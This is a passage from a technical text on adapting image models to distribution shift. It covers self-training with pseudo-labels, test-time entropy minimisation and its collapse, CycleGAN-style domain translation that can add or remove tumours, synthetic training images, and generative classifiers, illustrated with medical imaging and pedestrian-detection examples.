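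The difference between the two directions fits the coverage problem that limits importance weighting. Cityscapes was recorded by day in fairly good weather, so much of it resembles something in BDD100K, which also includes night scenes, rain and snow. Feature alignment could make BDD100K's night scenes look more like Cityscapes to a detector trained on Cityscapes, but the detector would still have no labelled example of a pedestrian at night. BDD100K also has far more training images, which probably explains part of the difference between the directions.

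## Learning from unlabelled deployment images

Feature alignment uses unlabelled target images to make the two domains look alike. Another approach, self-training, gives those images provisional labels, called pseudo-labels. A model trained on the labelled images predicts the pseudo-labels, and further training treats them as if they were correct.

Most methods for learning from unlabelled deployment images come from semi-supervised learning, which combines a few labelled images with many unlabelled ones. In its standard form, both sets come from the same distribution. A hospital with a new scanner has a harder problem, because most or all of its labelled images come from the old scanner.

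### Confident predictions on altered images

Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, combined two ideas. Training keeps a pseudo-label only if the model is confident, and it asks for the same answer after changes to the image that should not matter. Each unlabelled image goes through four steps:

1. The program makes a weakly altered copy, usually by flipping the image or shifting it slightly.
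2. The model predicts a probability for each class on this copy. If the highest is at least 0.95, that class becomes the pseudo-label. Otherwise the program skips the image for now.
3. The program makes a strongly altered copy, with heavy distortions and a blanked-out patch.
4. Training adjusts the model to predict the pseudo-label on the strongly altered copy.

The full loss is

loss = average over labelled images of −ln p(y | weak copy) + λ × average over unlabelled images of k × [−ln p(ŷ | strong copy)]

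where ŷ is the pseudo-label, k is 1 for a confident prediction and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the weight of the unlabelled images. If the model gives "pneumonia" a probability of 0.97 on the weak copy and 0.60 on the strong one, the image adds −ln 0.60 ≈ 0.51 to the second sum. At 0.90 on the weak copy, it would add nothing.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, FixMatch had an error rate of 5.1% with 250 labelled images, compared with 49.8% for pseudo-labels without the consistency step. But the labelled and unlabelled images came from the same collection.

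Both ideas assume that the classes form separate clusters. Training on confident predictions pushes the decision boundary away from regions dense with images, and consistency training spreads a label from one image to others like it. This works if the true boundary runs through a gap with few images. A distribution shift can close that gap by pushing two classes together. It can also open a wider gap somewhere else, for example between the images of two scanners, and self-training may then put the boundary there instead.

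### A slowly averaged teacher

A model's predictions fluctuate during training, and so do its pseudo-labels. *Mean teachers are better role models* (2017) steadied them with a second copy of the model, the teacher, which makes the predictions that the first copy, the student, learns from. After each training step, the program updates the teacher's weights:

teacher ← α × teacher + (1 − α) × student

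With α = 0.999, the teacher moves a thousandth of the way towards the student at each step, so a few bad updates hardly affect it.

*Unbiased Teacher for Semi-Supervised Object Detection* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2021) applied this to object detectors. A detector was trained on the labelled images, then copied to make the teacher and the student. The teacher drew boxes on weakly altered unlabelled images, and duplicates and low-scoring boxes were removed. The student then trained on strongly altered copies of the same images, using the remaining boxes to learn to recognise objects but not to position boxes, because a box's score measures confidence in its category and not the accuracy of its position.

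On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the method raised mean average precision from 9.1% to 20.8% when 1% of the training images had labels, and from 23.9% to 31.5% when 10% did. The labelled and unlabelled images again came from the same distribution.

### How a missed jaywalker becomes background

Uncertain predictions are harder to discard when training a detector than when training a classifier. A classifier's training set can leave out the whole image, but deleting a detector's low-scoring box around a person leaves the person in the image, and the student treats any region without a box as background.

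Suppose a teacher model labels frames from a new city that show 900 people on sidewalks and 100 jaywalkers, and the software keeps only the boxes that score at least 0.8.

| | On the sidewalk | Jaywalking |
|---|---|---|
| People in the frames | 900 | 100 |
| Labelled "pedestrian" | 810 | 30 |
| Treated as background | 90 | 70 |
| Share labelled "pedestrian" | 90% | 30% |

If the student cannot tell the people within a column apart, it minimizes its loss by giving each of them a score equal to the share labelled "pedestrian" in that column, which is 0.9 on the sidewalk and 0.3 in the road. When this student becomes the next teacher, all of its boxes for people on the sidewalk pass the threshold, and none of its boxes for jaywalkers do. The share of all pedestrians found has then risen from 84% to 90%, while the share of jaywalkers found has fallen from 30% to zero.

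Real detectors distinguish between jaywalkers, so the decline would be less abrupt. Labelled source images also limit the decline, but only if they contain jaywalkers. In this example, raising the share to 80% would take 250 labelled jaywalkers, given the same weight as the others.

Lowering the threshold would label more jaywalkers as pedestrians, but it would also label more shadows as pedestrians. *Adapt, Label, Distill* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the uncertain boxes and gives them zero weight, so the student doesn't learn to treat those regions as either pedestrians or background. If 65 of the 70 missed jaywalkers had an uncertain box, the student would still learn from 30 jaywalkers labelled "pedestrian" and from the five with no box, which would count as background. The share labelled "pedestrian" would then be 86%. In a test on photographs of waste, this change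 and weighting the other boxes by confidence together added only 1.6 points of mean average precision. The test did not separately measure the effect on objects that the teacher tended to miss, where the benefit should be largest.

Self-training can also copy mistakes in the source labels and, as Deshmukh and colleagues point out, amplify them. If the source annotators did not label people pushing bicycles, the teacher model will tend to miss them too.

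### Hospital slides and other real shifts

By 2021 self-training had done well on artificial shifts, such as the change from photographs to sketches. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) tested it on more realistic shifts, adding 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight datasets, five of them image datasets. The table gives results on new domains for four of the image datasets: accuracy at finding tumours in tissue slides from a new hospital, worst-region accuracy at classifying land use in satellite images, F1 for identifying animals at new camera traps, and accuracy at detecting wheat heads in new fields.

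| Training | Hospital slides | Satellite images | Camera traps | Wheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled source images only | 82.0% | 34.8% | 32.2% | 50.5% |
| Pseudo-labels | 67.7% | 33.7% | 30.3% | 42.7% |
| FixMatch | 71.0% | 32.1% | 31.0% | – |
| Noisy Student | 86.7% | 37.8% | 32.1% | 49.3% |
| SwAV | 91.4% | 36.3% | 29.0% | – |
| True labels for the extra images | – | 58.7% | 44.0% | – |

Noisy Student is a form of self-training that finishes training the teacher before using its labels. SwAV is a form of contrastive pretraining, which first trains a network to give similar features to altered copies of the same unlabelled image, and then trains it on the labelled source images.

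Plain pseudo-labels lowered accuracy at the new hospital by 14 points, although accuracy on held-out slides from the training hospitals rose slightly, from 90.6% to 91.3%. Results for new hospitals varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 7 to 8 points for the first two methods, so small differences in that column mean little. Sagawa and colleagues suspect that FixMatch did badly because it updates its pseudo-labels from the start of training, when many are wrong.

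The choice of image changes also mattered. Randomly altering the labelled training slides, including their colours, raised accuracy at the new hospital from 70.8% to 82.0% without any unlabelled images. Hospitals stain tissue differently, so colour changes imitate part of the real shift. No similarly simple change imitates a new forest behind an animal. The unlabelled camera-trap images also came from extra cameras, not the target ones.

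The last row shows how much more could be gained from the extra satellite images. With true labels for them, accuracy in the worst region was 21 points higher than with the best method that lacked those labels.

Other studies also found that the benefit depended on the dataset. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) found that self-training helped on the hospital slides but not on the satellite images, and attributes the lack of improvement to a mixture of several shifts in one test set. *Connect Later* (2024) found that contrastive pretraining produced a large gain on the slides but little on the camera-trap images.

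Contrastive pretraining followed by self-training has worked better than either method alone. *Complementary Benefits of Contrastive Learning and Self-Training Under Distribution Shift* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2023) tested this on eight benchmarks. Average target accuracy was 48.9% with source training alone, 57.0% with self-training, 62.4% with contrastive pretraining and 67.6% with both. On satellite images, self-training from scratch added 0.3 points to source training, but it added 3.5 points after pretraining, probably because pretraining makes the first pseudo-labels more accurate. The study assumed that class shares were the same in both domains, and the RLSbench experiments had shown that self-training can do harm when those shares differ severely.

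### Adapting in small steps

Self-training is safer when the images change gradually. Suppose a model reads one number from each image, with healthy patients at −1 and sick patients at 1, and flags anyone above 0. An ageing sensor then adds 0.8 to every reading each year. After three years the healthy patients are at 1.4, so the old model flags everyone and its pseudo-labels are useless. But after one year the groups are at −0.2 and 1.8, and the old cut-off still separates them. Retraining on these pseudo-labels moves the cut-off to the midpoint, 0.8, which also separates the groups in the second year. Retraining this way every year keeps every prediction right.

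Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, tested self-training on American high school portraits labelled by gender. A model trained on portraits from 1905 to 1935 was right on 98% of other portraits from those years and 75% of portraits from 1969 to 1973. Self-training directly on the later portraits raised accuracy on them to 77%. Self-training in chronological order on 14,000 unlabelled portraits from the years between raised it to 84%.

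They also proved a limit on how fast errors can grow. For linear models, each step satisfies

new loss ≤ 2/(1 − ρR) × old loss + α* + sampling term

The loss here is between 0 and 1 and never below the error rate. ρ is the furthest any image moves in one step, 1/R is the target margin between the images and the boundary, and α* is the lowest loss any allowed model could reach on the new images. If each step covers half the margin, the factor is 4, so a loss of 1% could grow to 64% in three steps, even with α* at zero and unlimited unlabelled images. The bound requires ρ to be smaller than the margin and the class shares to stay constant.

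The margin has to come from regularisation, a constraint that keeps the model's weights small. Without it, a model can fit its own pseudo-labels by becoming more confident while its boundary stays in place. When Kumar and colleagues removed regularisation, accuracy fell from 84% to 77% on the portraits and from 88% to 46% on gradually rotated digits.

Gradual self-training might suit driving footage that runs from noon through dusk into night, but a hospital that replaces its scanner overnight has no intermediate images. Mixing in growing numbers of the new scanner's images would probably not help, because the method brought no benefit when Kumar and colleagues created a shift that way.

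### Adapting during use

Some methods keep adjusting a model after its release, using only the images it receives. *Tent* (2020) does this by lowering the entropy of the predictions,

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + pₖ ln pₖ)

where p₁ to pₖ are the probabilities of the k classes. With two classes, a prediction of 50% has an entropy of 0.69 and one of 99% has an entropy of 0.06, so training pushes the model towards confident answers. Tent adjusts only the numbers that rescale and shift the network's features.

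A collapsed model gives every image the same class with complete certainty, so its predictions have an entropy of zero, the lowest possible. Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, studied how collapse happens, using tissue slides from five hospitals. In one transfer, about half the target slides were normal, but the unadapted model called 85% of all target slides normal. Lowering the entropy raised this to 100%. In another transfer, the model first called 63% of the slides normal, and the same method improved this to 52%.

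Nielen and colleagues attribute the difference to how the slides clustered. In the first transfer, the shift had moved more than half the tumour slides across the decision boundary into the normal cluster. Lowering the entropy tightened this merged cluster and drew in more slides from the other side of the boundary. Average results can hide such failures. Averaged over all pairs of hospitals, entropy minimisation raised one network's balanced accuracy from 87.4% to 87.9%, but accuracy fell to about 50% on a substantial fraction of the pairs.

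Their remedy weights each image's loss in inverse proportion to the share of images predicted to be in the same class. With shares of 85% and 15%, images called normal get a weight of 0.59 and those called tumour get 3.33, so both groups have equal influence. This raised the average to 96.5% and prevented collapse on every pair. The remedy suits these slides because about half of them show tumours. In a screening programme where 1% of patients are sick, giving the two predicted classes equal influence could produce many false alarms.

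Small or skewed batches also cause problems for networks that normalise each feature using the mean and standard deviation of the current batch. Suppose a feature is 1 in sick patients and 0 in healthy ones. In a batch with equal numbers of each, it becomes 1 for the sick and −1 for the healthy. With nine sick patients and one healthy one, it becomes about 0.33 for the sick. In a batch of one it is always 0, so it no longer shows whether the patient is sick. *Temporal Test-Time Adaptation with State-Space Models* (2024) reports that methods relying on batch statistics fell to nearly random guessing on satellite images at the smallest batch sizes. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023) reports that a batch containing several kinds of shift also gives poor estimates of the mean and variance, and recommends networks that do not normalise over the batch.

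Adaptation can still fail with a network that does not use batch statistics. Nielen and colleagues tested an adaptation method called ROID on such a network, using artificially corrupted photographs in 1,000 classes. ROID raised accuracy from 31.4% to 46.8% under standard conditions, but accuracy fell to 2.7% when a single class dominated each batch, and to 0.1%, the level of random guessing, when images arrived one at a time.

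### What a few target labels add

Even one label can settle a question that unlabelled images leave open. In the earlier example where the target images were either all positive or all negative, labelling one image would show which. *When few labeled target data suffice* (2025) develops this idea into a theory in which a few labels are enough to choose among candidate models that differ from a base model in only a few directions.

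Saito, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Semi-supervised Domain Adaptation via Minimax Entropy*, extended deep adaptation methods to use one or three labelled target images per class. They found that alignment methods such as DANN often did no better than training on only the labelled source and target images, and sometimes did worse.

Their own method represents each class by a prototype, a typical set of features. Most of the labels come from source images, so the prototypes start close to the source. The classifier lowers L − λH, where L is the loss on labelled images and H is the average entropy on unlabelled target images. This moves the prototypes towards the target images. The encoder lowers L + λH, which gathers the target images around the prototypes. In one transfer, the method reduced the error by 11.3% compared with training on the labelled images alone. Saito and colleagues used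 additional target labels to choose settings. The networks they tested are now old.

In *Simple Supervision Is Hard to Beat*, Zhang, Xu and Agrawal (2026) measured what labels add to four newer self-training methods for detectors. They adapted a detector trained on Cityscapes to daytime images from BDD100K, then repeated the adaptation with labels for a random 5% of the target images. They used these labels for ordinary supervised training alongside the pseudo-labels. The table gives mean average precision at an IoU of 0.5.

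| Self-training method | No target labels | 5% of target images labelled |
|---|---|---|
| PETS | 36.2% | 40.5% |
| LPU | 21.1% | 39.4% |
| LPLD | 28.5% | 38.1% |
| DDT | 34.8% | 48.4% |

LPU without labels did worse than the unadapted detector, which scored 26.2%. A detector trained with all the target labels scored 58.0%. When the target was Cityscapes with artificial fog, DDT's score rose from 53.7% without labels to 55.4% with 1% of the images labelled, 58.7% with 5% and 59.9% with 10%. Labelling 5% of the images raised its average precision for people from 59.3% to 62.6%.

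Zhang and colleagues also tried ten ways of using the same labels to guide the self-training, and none helped consistently. One used the labelled images to learn which rejected boxes probably contained real objects, then restored similar boxes elsewhere. It raised the scores of three of the four methods by 0.6 to 2.1 points on BDD100K, but lowered the scores of three of the four by 5 to 7 points in fog.

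Labelling randomly chosen frames is also a poor way to find rare cases such as jaywalkers. Annotators' time would probably be better spent on frames where lidar registers an object but the camera detector draws no box.

These experiments measure how much labels improve self-training, so they leave open whether self-training improves on using the labels alone. Yang and colleagues tested this on six specialised image collections, with about 5% of the images in each labelled. They trained a small detector in three ways: on the labelled images alone, with added pseudo-labels from a detector of the same kind, and with added pseudo-labels from SAM 3, a large pretrained model that they had further trained on the same 5%. The table gives mean average precision, averaged over stricter and looser overlap requirements.

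| Collection | Labels only | Own pseudo-labels | SAM 3 pseudo-labels | SAM 3 itself | All images labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste sorting | 30.8% | 36.3% | 51.6% | 58.8% | 54.1% |
| Industrial | 60.4% | 60.1% | 68.1% | 64.0% | 69.9% |
| Floating waste | 36.4% | 38.9% | 40.0% | 41.1% | 50.3% |
| Aerial | 12.5% | 14.1% | 18.5% | 27.1% | 20.3% |
| Medical X-ray | 73.0% | 73.3% | 69.8% | 67.5% | 77.1% |
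| Pigs | 60.8% | 61.7% | 61.7% | 60.7% | 72.6% |

At an equal labelling budget, the detector's own pseudo-labels added 1.7 points on average and SAM 3's added 5.9. The gain depended on the teacher. SAM 3's pseudo-labels helped on the first four collections, where it was clearly better than the small detector. On the X-rays, SAM 3 was 5.5 points worse than a detector trained on the labels alone, and learning from it lowered that detector's score by 3.2 points.

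## Generating the missing images

Self-training still needs images from the target domain, and some of the images that matter most may not exist yet. A car maker may have almost no frames of jaywalkers, and a hospital may have labelled scans only from the machine it is replacing. Engineers can try to make the missing images with a generative model, a network that learns to produce images like the ones it trained on. The model can translate real images into another domain's style or create new labelled examples. It can also help engineers judge whether a new image resembles its training images, because a network that can generate chest X-rays must have learned something about how they usually look.

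### Translating one domain into another

A hospital with a new scanner could translate its labelled old scans into the new scanner's style, keep the labels and train on the result. This would be fairly easy if it had scanned the same patients on both machines, but usually it has only two unrelated sets of scans. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) handles this case with CycleGAN, which trains two translators together. G turns source images (here, the old scans) into the style of the target images (the new scans), and F does the reverse.

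Another network, the discriminator D, estimates the probability that an image is a real target image. D trains to raise the following quantity, and G trains to lower it:

average of ln D(t) over target images t + average of ln(1 − D(G(s))) over source images s

A second discriminator does the same job for F. The contest resembles the one in DANN, but it compares whole images instead of features.

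If G fools D completely, the translated images as a group have the same distribution as real target images. That leaves open which source image turns into which target-style image, and Zhu and colleagues point out that infinitely many translations would pass. They therefore added a cycle loss, which penalises a round trip that does not return to the original image:

cycle loss = average |F(G(s)) − s| + average |G(F(t)) − t|

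Here |·| adds up the absolute differences over all pixels. The cycle loss has a weight of 10 in the full loss.

The round trip can succeed even when every label is wrong. Suppose half the scans in each domain show a tumour. G could erase every tumour and paint one into every healthy scan, and F could undo both changes. In *CyCADA*, Hoffman, Tzeng and colleagues (2017) saw this kind of error when they translated photographs of house numbers into the style of handwritten digits. Some photographs turned into a convincing handwritten version of a different digit, then back into the original.

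CyCADA adds a semantic loss to prevent this. A classifier trained on the labelled source images predicts each image's class before and after translation, and the loss penalises any disagreement. The method also aligns features, as DANN does. A digit classifier trained on the untranslated house numbers classified 67.1% of handwritten digits correctly. Translation alone raised this to 70.3%, and translation with feature alignment raised it to 90.4%. Training on labelled handwritten digits gave 99.2%.

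Hoffman and colleagues also translated 24,966 labelled frames from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* into the style of Cityscapes, then trained a network on them to label every pixel of a street image. They left out the semantic loss here because it needed too much memory. The table gives results on real Cityscapes images. The score for each class is the IoU between the pixels the network assigned to that class and the pixels the annotators assigned to it.

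| | Game images, no adaptation | CyCADA | Real labelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 26.0% | 85.2% | 96.4% |
| Car | 40.0% | 76.9% | 89.4% |
| Person | 24.5% | 50.5% | 65.6% |
| Rider | 0.0% | 9.0% | 35.9% |
| Bicycle | 0.0% | 0.0% | 65.1% |
| Mean of 19 classes | 17.9% | 35.4% | 60.3% |
| Share of all pixels correct | 54.0% | 83.6% | 93.1% |

CyCADA closed about three quarters of the gap to training on real labels when measured by the share of correct pixels, but about 41% when measured by the mean over classes. The two figures differ because roads and buildings fill most of the pixels. The game frames contained few bicycles, so there was little to translate. A newer network did better on bicycles, rising from 1.4% to 20.4%, but it reached 73.6% when trained on real labels.

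The translator also tended to add a hood ornament at the bottom of the frame, which was harmless because hood ornaments were not a detection target.

### Tumours that appear and disappear

In medical images, the same pressure to match the target can change the diagnosis. In *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) trained CycleGANs to convert brain MRIs from one type, FLAIR, to another, T1. Half the source images showed a tumour. They varied the share of target training images with a tumour from 0% to 100% in 11 steps, then translated 300 new images and ran a tumour classifier on the results.

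The classifier found more tumours in the translated images when the target set contained more of them. CycleGAN removed tumours from sick patients' scans when no target image had a tumour, and added them to healthy patients' scans when every target image had one. The classifier was only 80% accurate, but the trend and the example images leave little doubt about the effect. Cohen and colleagues call their example a caricature, since few real datasets are so one-sided.

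A milder mismatch still forces some changes. If a fraction πₛ of the source scans and a fraction πₜ of the target scans show tumours, a translation that matches the target distribution perfectly must change the class of at least |πₛ − πₜ| of the scans. With 50% in the source and 10% in the target, at least 40 of every 100 translated scans lose a tumour. The cycle loss may not prevent this, because the translator can hide a faint trace of the original in the translated image and use it to restore the tumour when translating back. *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), a review of cancer imaging, describes evidence that CycleGAN learned to hide source features in this way.

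Cohen and colleagues advise doctors not to read translated images, but they do not discourage using them as training data. Training on them is also risky, because translation can change what a scan shows while its label stays the same. In the example above, the 40 scans that lost their tumours would still be labelled "tumour", so at least 80% of the positive labels would be wrong. Balancing the two sets of scans first would help, but requires knowing roughly which target patients are sick.

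Training on paired images reduces the problem but does not remove it. Cohen and colleagues tested two methods that do this. The one with a discriminator gave more stable classes than CycleGAN, but its pixel errors still varied with the share of tumours. The other only minimised pixel differences and was the least biased, though it could not translate tumours properly if its training images contained none.

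Another way to protect the anatomy is to restrict what a translator can change. In *Learning to Harmonize Cross-vendor X-ray Images by Non-linear Image Dynamics Correction*, Lu, Wang and colleagues treat differences between manufacturers' X-rays as an exposure problem and correct them with a brightness curve. A single curve applied to the whole image changes all pixels of the same brightness equally, so it cannot add a tumour, though it could make a faint one harder to see. The team found that linear corrections, like the one that helped with glaucoma, were not enough for these X-rays. In *Anatomy-Guided Multi-Path CycleGAN for Lung CT Kernel Harmonization*, Krishnan, Li and colleagues (2025) keep the more flexible CycleGAN but use anatomy to guide it.

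Simulation can supply the matched pairs that hospitals lack. Zarei, Abadi and colleagues (2026), in *Virtual Imaging-Guided Harmonization of Chest X-rays Using a Generative Adversarial Neural Network*, trained a network entirely on simulated X-rays to convert any chest X-ray into a noise-free, unprocessed version. On X-rays of a physical test object, the variability of chest-specific quality measures fell from 0.255 to 0.026. When they trained and tested a classifier on converted NIH images, results improved consistently for conditions of the heart and of the lining around the lungs. Results were mixed for findings that depend on texture, possibly because removing noise also removes some of the fine texture a diagnosis needs.

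### Synthetic patients

A generator can also create a new image of a requested kind instead of translating an existing scan. Most recent generators are diffusion models. In training, the program adds random noise to an image, and the network learns to predict that noise from the noisy image and a label such as "melanoma". To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step.

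In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (2024), Ktena, Wiles and colleagues trained diffusion models on labelled and unlabelled medical images. They generated images with chosen diagnoses and, in some tests, a chosen hospital or patient group. They kept each disease as common as in the original data but made the hospitals or groups equally common. They then trained a classifier on both the real and synthetic images.

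| Task | Test images | Unlabelled test-domain images in the generator's training | Reported relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in tissue slides | New hospital | No | 48.5% in accuracy, with colour augmentation |
| Five findings in chest X-rays | NIH, after training on Stanford images | No | 5.2% in mean AUROC |
| High-risk skin conditions | Australia, after training on US images | Yes | 63.5% in sensitivity |

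The 48.5% gain overstates how much the synthetic slides helped, because the gain over a classifier that used colour augmentation but no synthetic images was only 3.2%. If both figures are relative, colour augmentation alone raised accuracy by about 44%, since 1.485/1.032 ≈ 1.44. The synthetic images helped more when labels were scarce, sometimes matching the results other methods achieved with 100 times as many labelled images.

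The skin result comes from an artificially difficult test in which the researchers cut one sex to at most 100 training images. A 63.5% relative gain could mean a rise from 20% to 33% or from 50% to 82%, and the difference would matter to patients. The generator had also trained on unlabelled Australian images, so this was adaptation to a known target. The chest X-ray result is smaller but more relevant to a hospital that has provided no images. There, the synthetic images also reduced the difference in AUROC between men and women by 44.6%.

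In a 2023 preprint by Ktena and colleagues, three dermatologists each looked at 488 synthetic skin images and considered half of them good enough to diagnose. On those, their first choice matched the intended condition 56% of the time. Other dermatologists were right 54% of the time on real images of the same conditions, so the usable synthetic images seem about as recognisable as real ones. The preprint also reports that synthetic images reduced the MMD between the domains' features by 18.6% compared with ordinary augmentation. This is consistent with the better results on new images, although matching features can also do harm.

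The generator learned from fewer than 50 melanoma images. If those images lacked some form of melanoma, the new ones would probably lack it too, no matter how many the generator produced. Ktena and colleagues warn that a generator may show only part of a disease's range, or produce images that do not match their labels, which would teach the classifier to make confident mistakes. Real images remained more important in dermatology than in the other two tasks.

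Generated images can also help test a classifier. *AI alignment in medical imaging* uses a generative model to check whether a classifier has a hidden dependence on a patient attribute, meaning that its diagnosis would change if only that attribute were changed. The result is hard to interpret if the generator changes signs of disease along with the attribute, as CycleGAN did with tumours.

### Jaywalkers to order

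A generator or driving simulator can produce jaywalkers in any light, pose or clothing. The set of 100,000 frames described earlier contained only about ten. Adding 5,000 generated jaywalker frames would give a detector far more variety, but jaywalkers would then appear in 4.8% of training frames, nearly 500 times the true rate. The detector's scores for jaywalkers would be too high unless engineers corrected them, as they would for a change in disease prevalence.

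The generated frames could also create a shortcut. If nearly all frames with jaywalkers are synthetic and all the others are real, traces of the generator predict jaywalkers almost perfectly. By the formula for a model that recognises only the source of an image, a frame classifier could reach an AUROC of

½ + ½ × (5,000/5,010 − 0) ≈ 0.999

without detecting a single person. The early COVID-19 datasets had the same flaw. Generating empty streets as well would force the model to look for the person in synthetic frames, but the traces would still mark the frames in which jaywalkers are common. Passing the real frames through the same generator would weaken that clue.

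Such traces can also do harm directly, as rendering artefacts seem to have done to BEVDet in the camera-placement experiment.

Simulated scenes may also differ from real ones in ways that better graphics would not fix. Saenko told Arora that simulation is a very narrow domain because its designers control everything. Her students trained a network to fly a small drone. It did well in simulation but crashed on a real one, and finding and fixing the problem took at least six months. A road simulator has a similar weakness if its pedestrians behave only as its designers expect. Uber's software did not account for jaywalkers, and a simulator built on the same assumption would not have contained any.

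### What a generator cannot know

Let U stand for the unknown facts about an unseen hospital, such as its scanner settings and referral rules. Let K stand for everything the generator draws on, including its training images, its prompts, its pretrained weights and any physics built into it. The generator computes its images g from K and random numbers. The random numbers have nothing to do with the hospital, so

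p(U | K, g) = p(U | K)

Generated images therefore add no evidence about the hospital beyond what K already contains, however many there are. Mount Sinai's archive, for example, stored its emergency department's X-rays with black and white reversed. A generator trained only on NIH images would produce the same pictures whether or not Mount Sinai did this. An engineer could ask for reversed images, but then the information would come from the engineer.

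Generated images can still improve a model, because networks often fail to use all the information in their training data. A dataset with jaywalkers by day and people on sidewalks at night contains much of what a generator needs to draw a jaywalker at night, but a detector trained on the same images may not learn to detect one. This probably explains the gain on NIH X-rays from a generator trained only on Stanford images.

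Ktena and colleagues argue that a perfect generator would allow perfect performance when every group is equally represented, and that results should improve as generators do. However, a generator that perfectly models one hospital's images still models only that hospital, so better generators help with a new site only if they are also trained on more varied data.

The limit is less restrictive when K is large. Broad pretraining can teach a generator how X-rays from many machines look, and physics can predict images that nobody has taken. When an X-ray beam of intensity I₀ crosses k layers of tissue, the intensity that reaches the detector is roughly

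I = I₀ × exp(−(μ₁d₁ + … + μₖdₖ))

where dᵢ is the thickness of each layer and μᵢ is how strongly it absorbs X-rays. A CT scan gives an estimate of μ at every point in the body, so a program can calculate an X-ray from any angle. If someone has outlined the bones in the CT scan, the program can calculate their outlines in the X-ray too.

Researchers at MIT, Massachusetts General Hospital and Harvard Medical School used both kinds of knowledge to train FleXray, which outlines 60 anatomical structures in X-rays. According to a Russian news report, *MIT разработала ИИ-модель для рентгена* (2026), they simulated X-rays from labelled CT scans, then used a pretrained image editor to add realistic noise, exposure differences and text markers. FleXray had a mean Dice score of 0.875 on eight sets of real X-rays. A Dice score is twice the area two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas, so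 1 is a perfect match. FleXray beat three other general-purpose models on seven of the eight sets.

Separate networks trained on real labelled images from each set did better, with a mean of 0.914. Those networks could learn each set's image style and its annotators' habits, which FleXray could not learn in advance. Still, the difference is small enough that FleXray would be useful to a hospital with no labelled X-rays.

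Bones are well suited to image generation because anatomy and physics largely determine how they look. Engineers can't use either to predict how many of a hospital's patients have pneumonia or when its doctors refer someone with early retinopathy. They can generate images for many possible scanner settings in the hope of covering the hospital's own, but someone has to look at images from the hospital to check that they have.

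### Why a likely image may be unfamiliar

A generative model that estimates p(x), the probability density of an image under its training distribution, can assign a higher density to an unfamiliar image than to its training images. Software that flags only images with a low p(x) can therefore miss unfamiliar ones.

Suppose a model describes each of d pixel values as independent, with mean m and standard deviation σ. Then

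ln p(x) = −(d/2) × ln(2πσ²) − [(x₁ − m)² + … + (x_d − m)²] / (2σ²)

The first term is the same for every image. The second averages −d/2 for images like the training images. If a faulty scanner halves the contrast, so that the pixels have the same mean but half the standard deviation, the second term averages −d/8. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, d is 150,528, so the low-contrast images score about 56,000 higher on the logarithmic scale. A blank image with every pixel equal to m has the highest possible score.

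The model would practically never generate that blank image. It gives the blank image a higher density than any other, but there are vastly more images with ordinary contrast, so almost all the probability lies among them. Flagging unusually high densities as well as low ones would catch the washed-out scans, but it would miss an unfamiliar image whose density falls in the normal range, such as random noise with the right mean and standard deviation. Deep generative models also learn shapes and the relations between pixels, so they would reject that noise more easily, but they can still give other unfamiliar images a normal or high density.

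Density also depends on how a file stores brightness. If software replaces each value x with h(x), where h is an increasing curve such as a gamma correction, ln p changes by

−[ln h′(x₁) + … + ln h′(x_d)]

where h′ is the slope of the curve. This amount differs between dark and bright images, so the change can reverse which of two images seems more familiar, although both contain the same information as before.

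### Classifying with a generative model

Comparing densities between classes is more useful, because anything that affects every class equally cancels out. An ordinary classifier learns p(y | x) directly. A generative classifier learns what the images in each class look like, p(x | y), and picks the class with the highest p(x | y) × p(y). With a diffusion model, the program adds noise to the image, asks the network to predict the noise once for each possible label, and chooses the label that gives the smallest average error. (This assumes that the classes are equally common.)

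Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, tested whether generative classifiers rely less on shortcuts. An ordinary classifier can stop learning once a shortcut works. With the usual loss, −ln p, the training signal for an image is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability given to the correct label. If a hospital's marker on a chest X-ray already raises p to 0.99, only 1% of the maximum signal remains for learning about the disease. A generative classifier has to model the whole image, so it keeps learning about the lungs as well as the marker.

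The table gives accuracy on four image tests, measured at the new hospital in the first row and on the group with the lowest accuracy in the other rows. The middle column gives the best result from three other methods for reducing reliance on shortcuts.

| Test | Ordinary classifier | Best other method | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in slides from a new hospital | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
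| Land use in satellite images | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| Hair colour in portraits | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Birds on misleading backgrounds | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |

The generative classifier did best on all four, though only barely for hair colour. Li and colleagues describe the hospital results as noisy, and contrastive pretraining had done about as well in the WILDS study.

The generative image models were also much larger, with 395 million weights compared with 26 million for the smallest ordinary network. Larger ordinary networks did no better on the bird images, so size is probably not the explanation. In a test on written comments, Li and colleagues gave both kinds of model the same size and design. The generative model was right on 61.4% of the worst group, compared with 35.7% for the ordinary model, but its overall accuracy was lower (79.8% compared with 91.4%).

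A generative classifier can still use a shortcut. Li and colleagues tested simple models on artificial data with one reliable feature and one shortcut that was right 90% of the time. When the reliable feature varied little within each class, the generative model barely relied on the shortcut after as few as 16 examples, while the ordinary model needed thousands. When they made the reliable feature four times as variable, the generative model did worse than the ordinary one on both familiar and shifted data. Chest X-rays may resemble the second case, because signs of pneumonia vary a lot between patients while a hospital's marker hardly varies. If every sick patient in the training data came from one hospital, the model would also learn the marker as part of the disease.

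The method is also slow. With two classes and 100 noise samples, each diagnosis takes 200 passes through a large network, while an ordinary classifier needs one. Li and colleagues say the method currently requires too much computation to be practical.

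## Training on more sites and with large pretrained models

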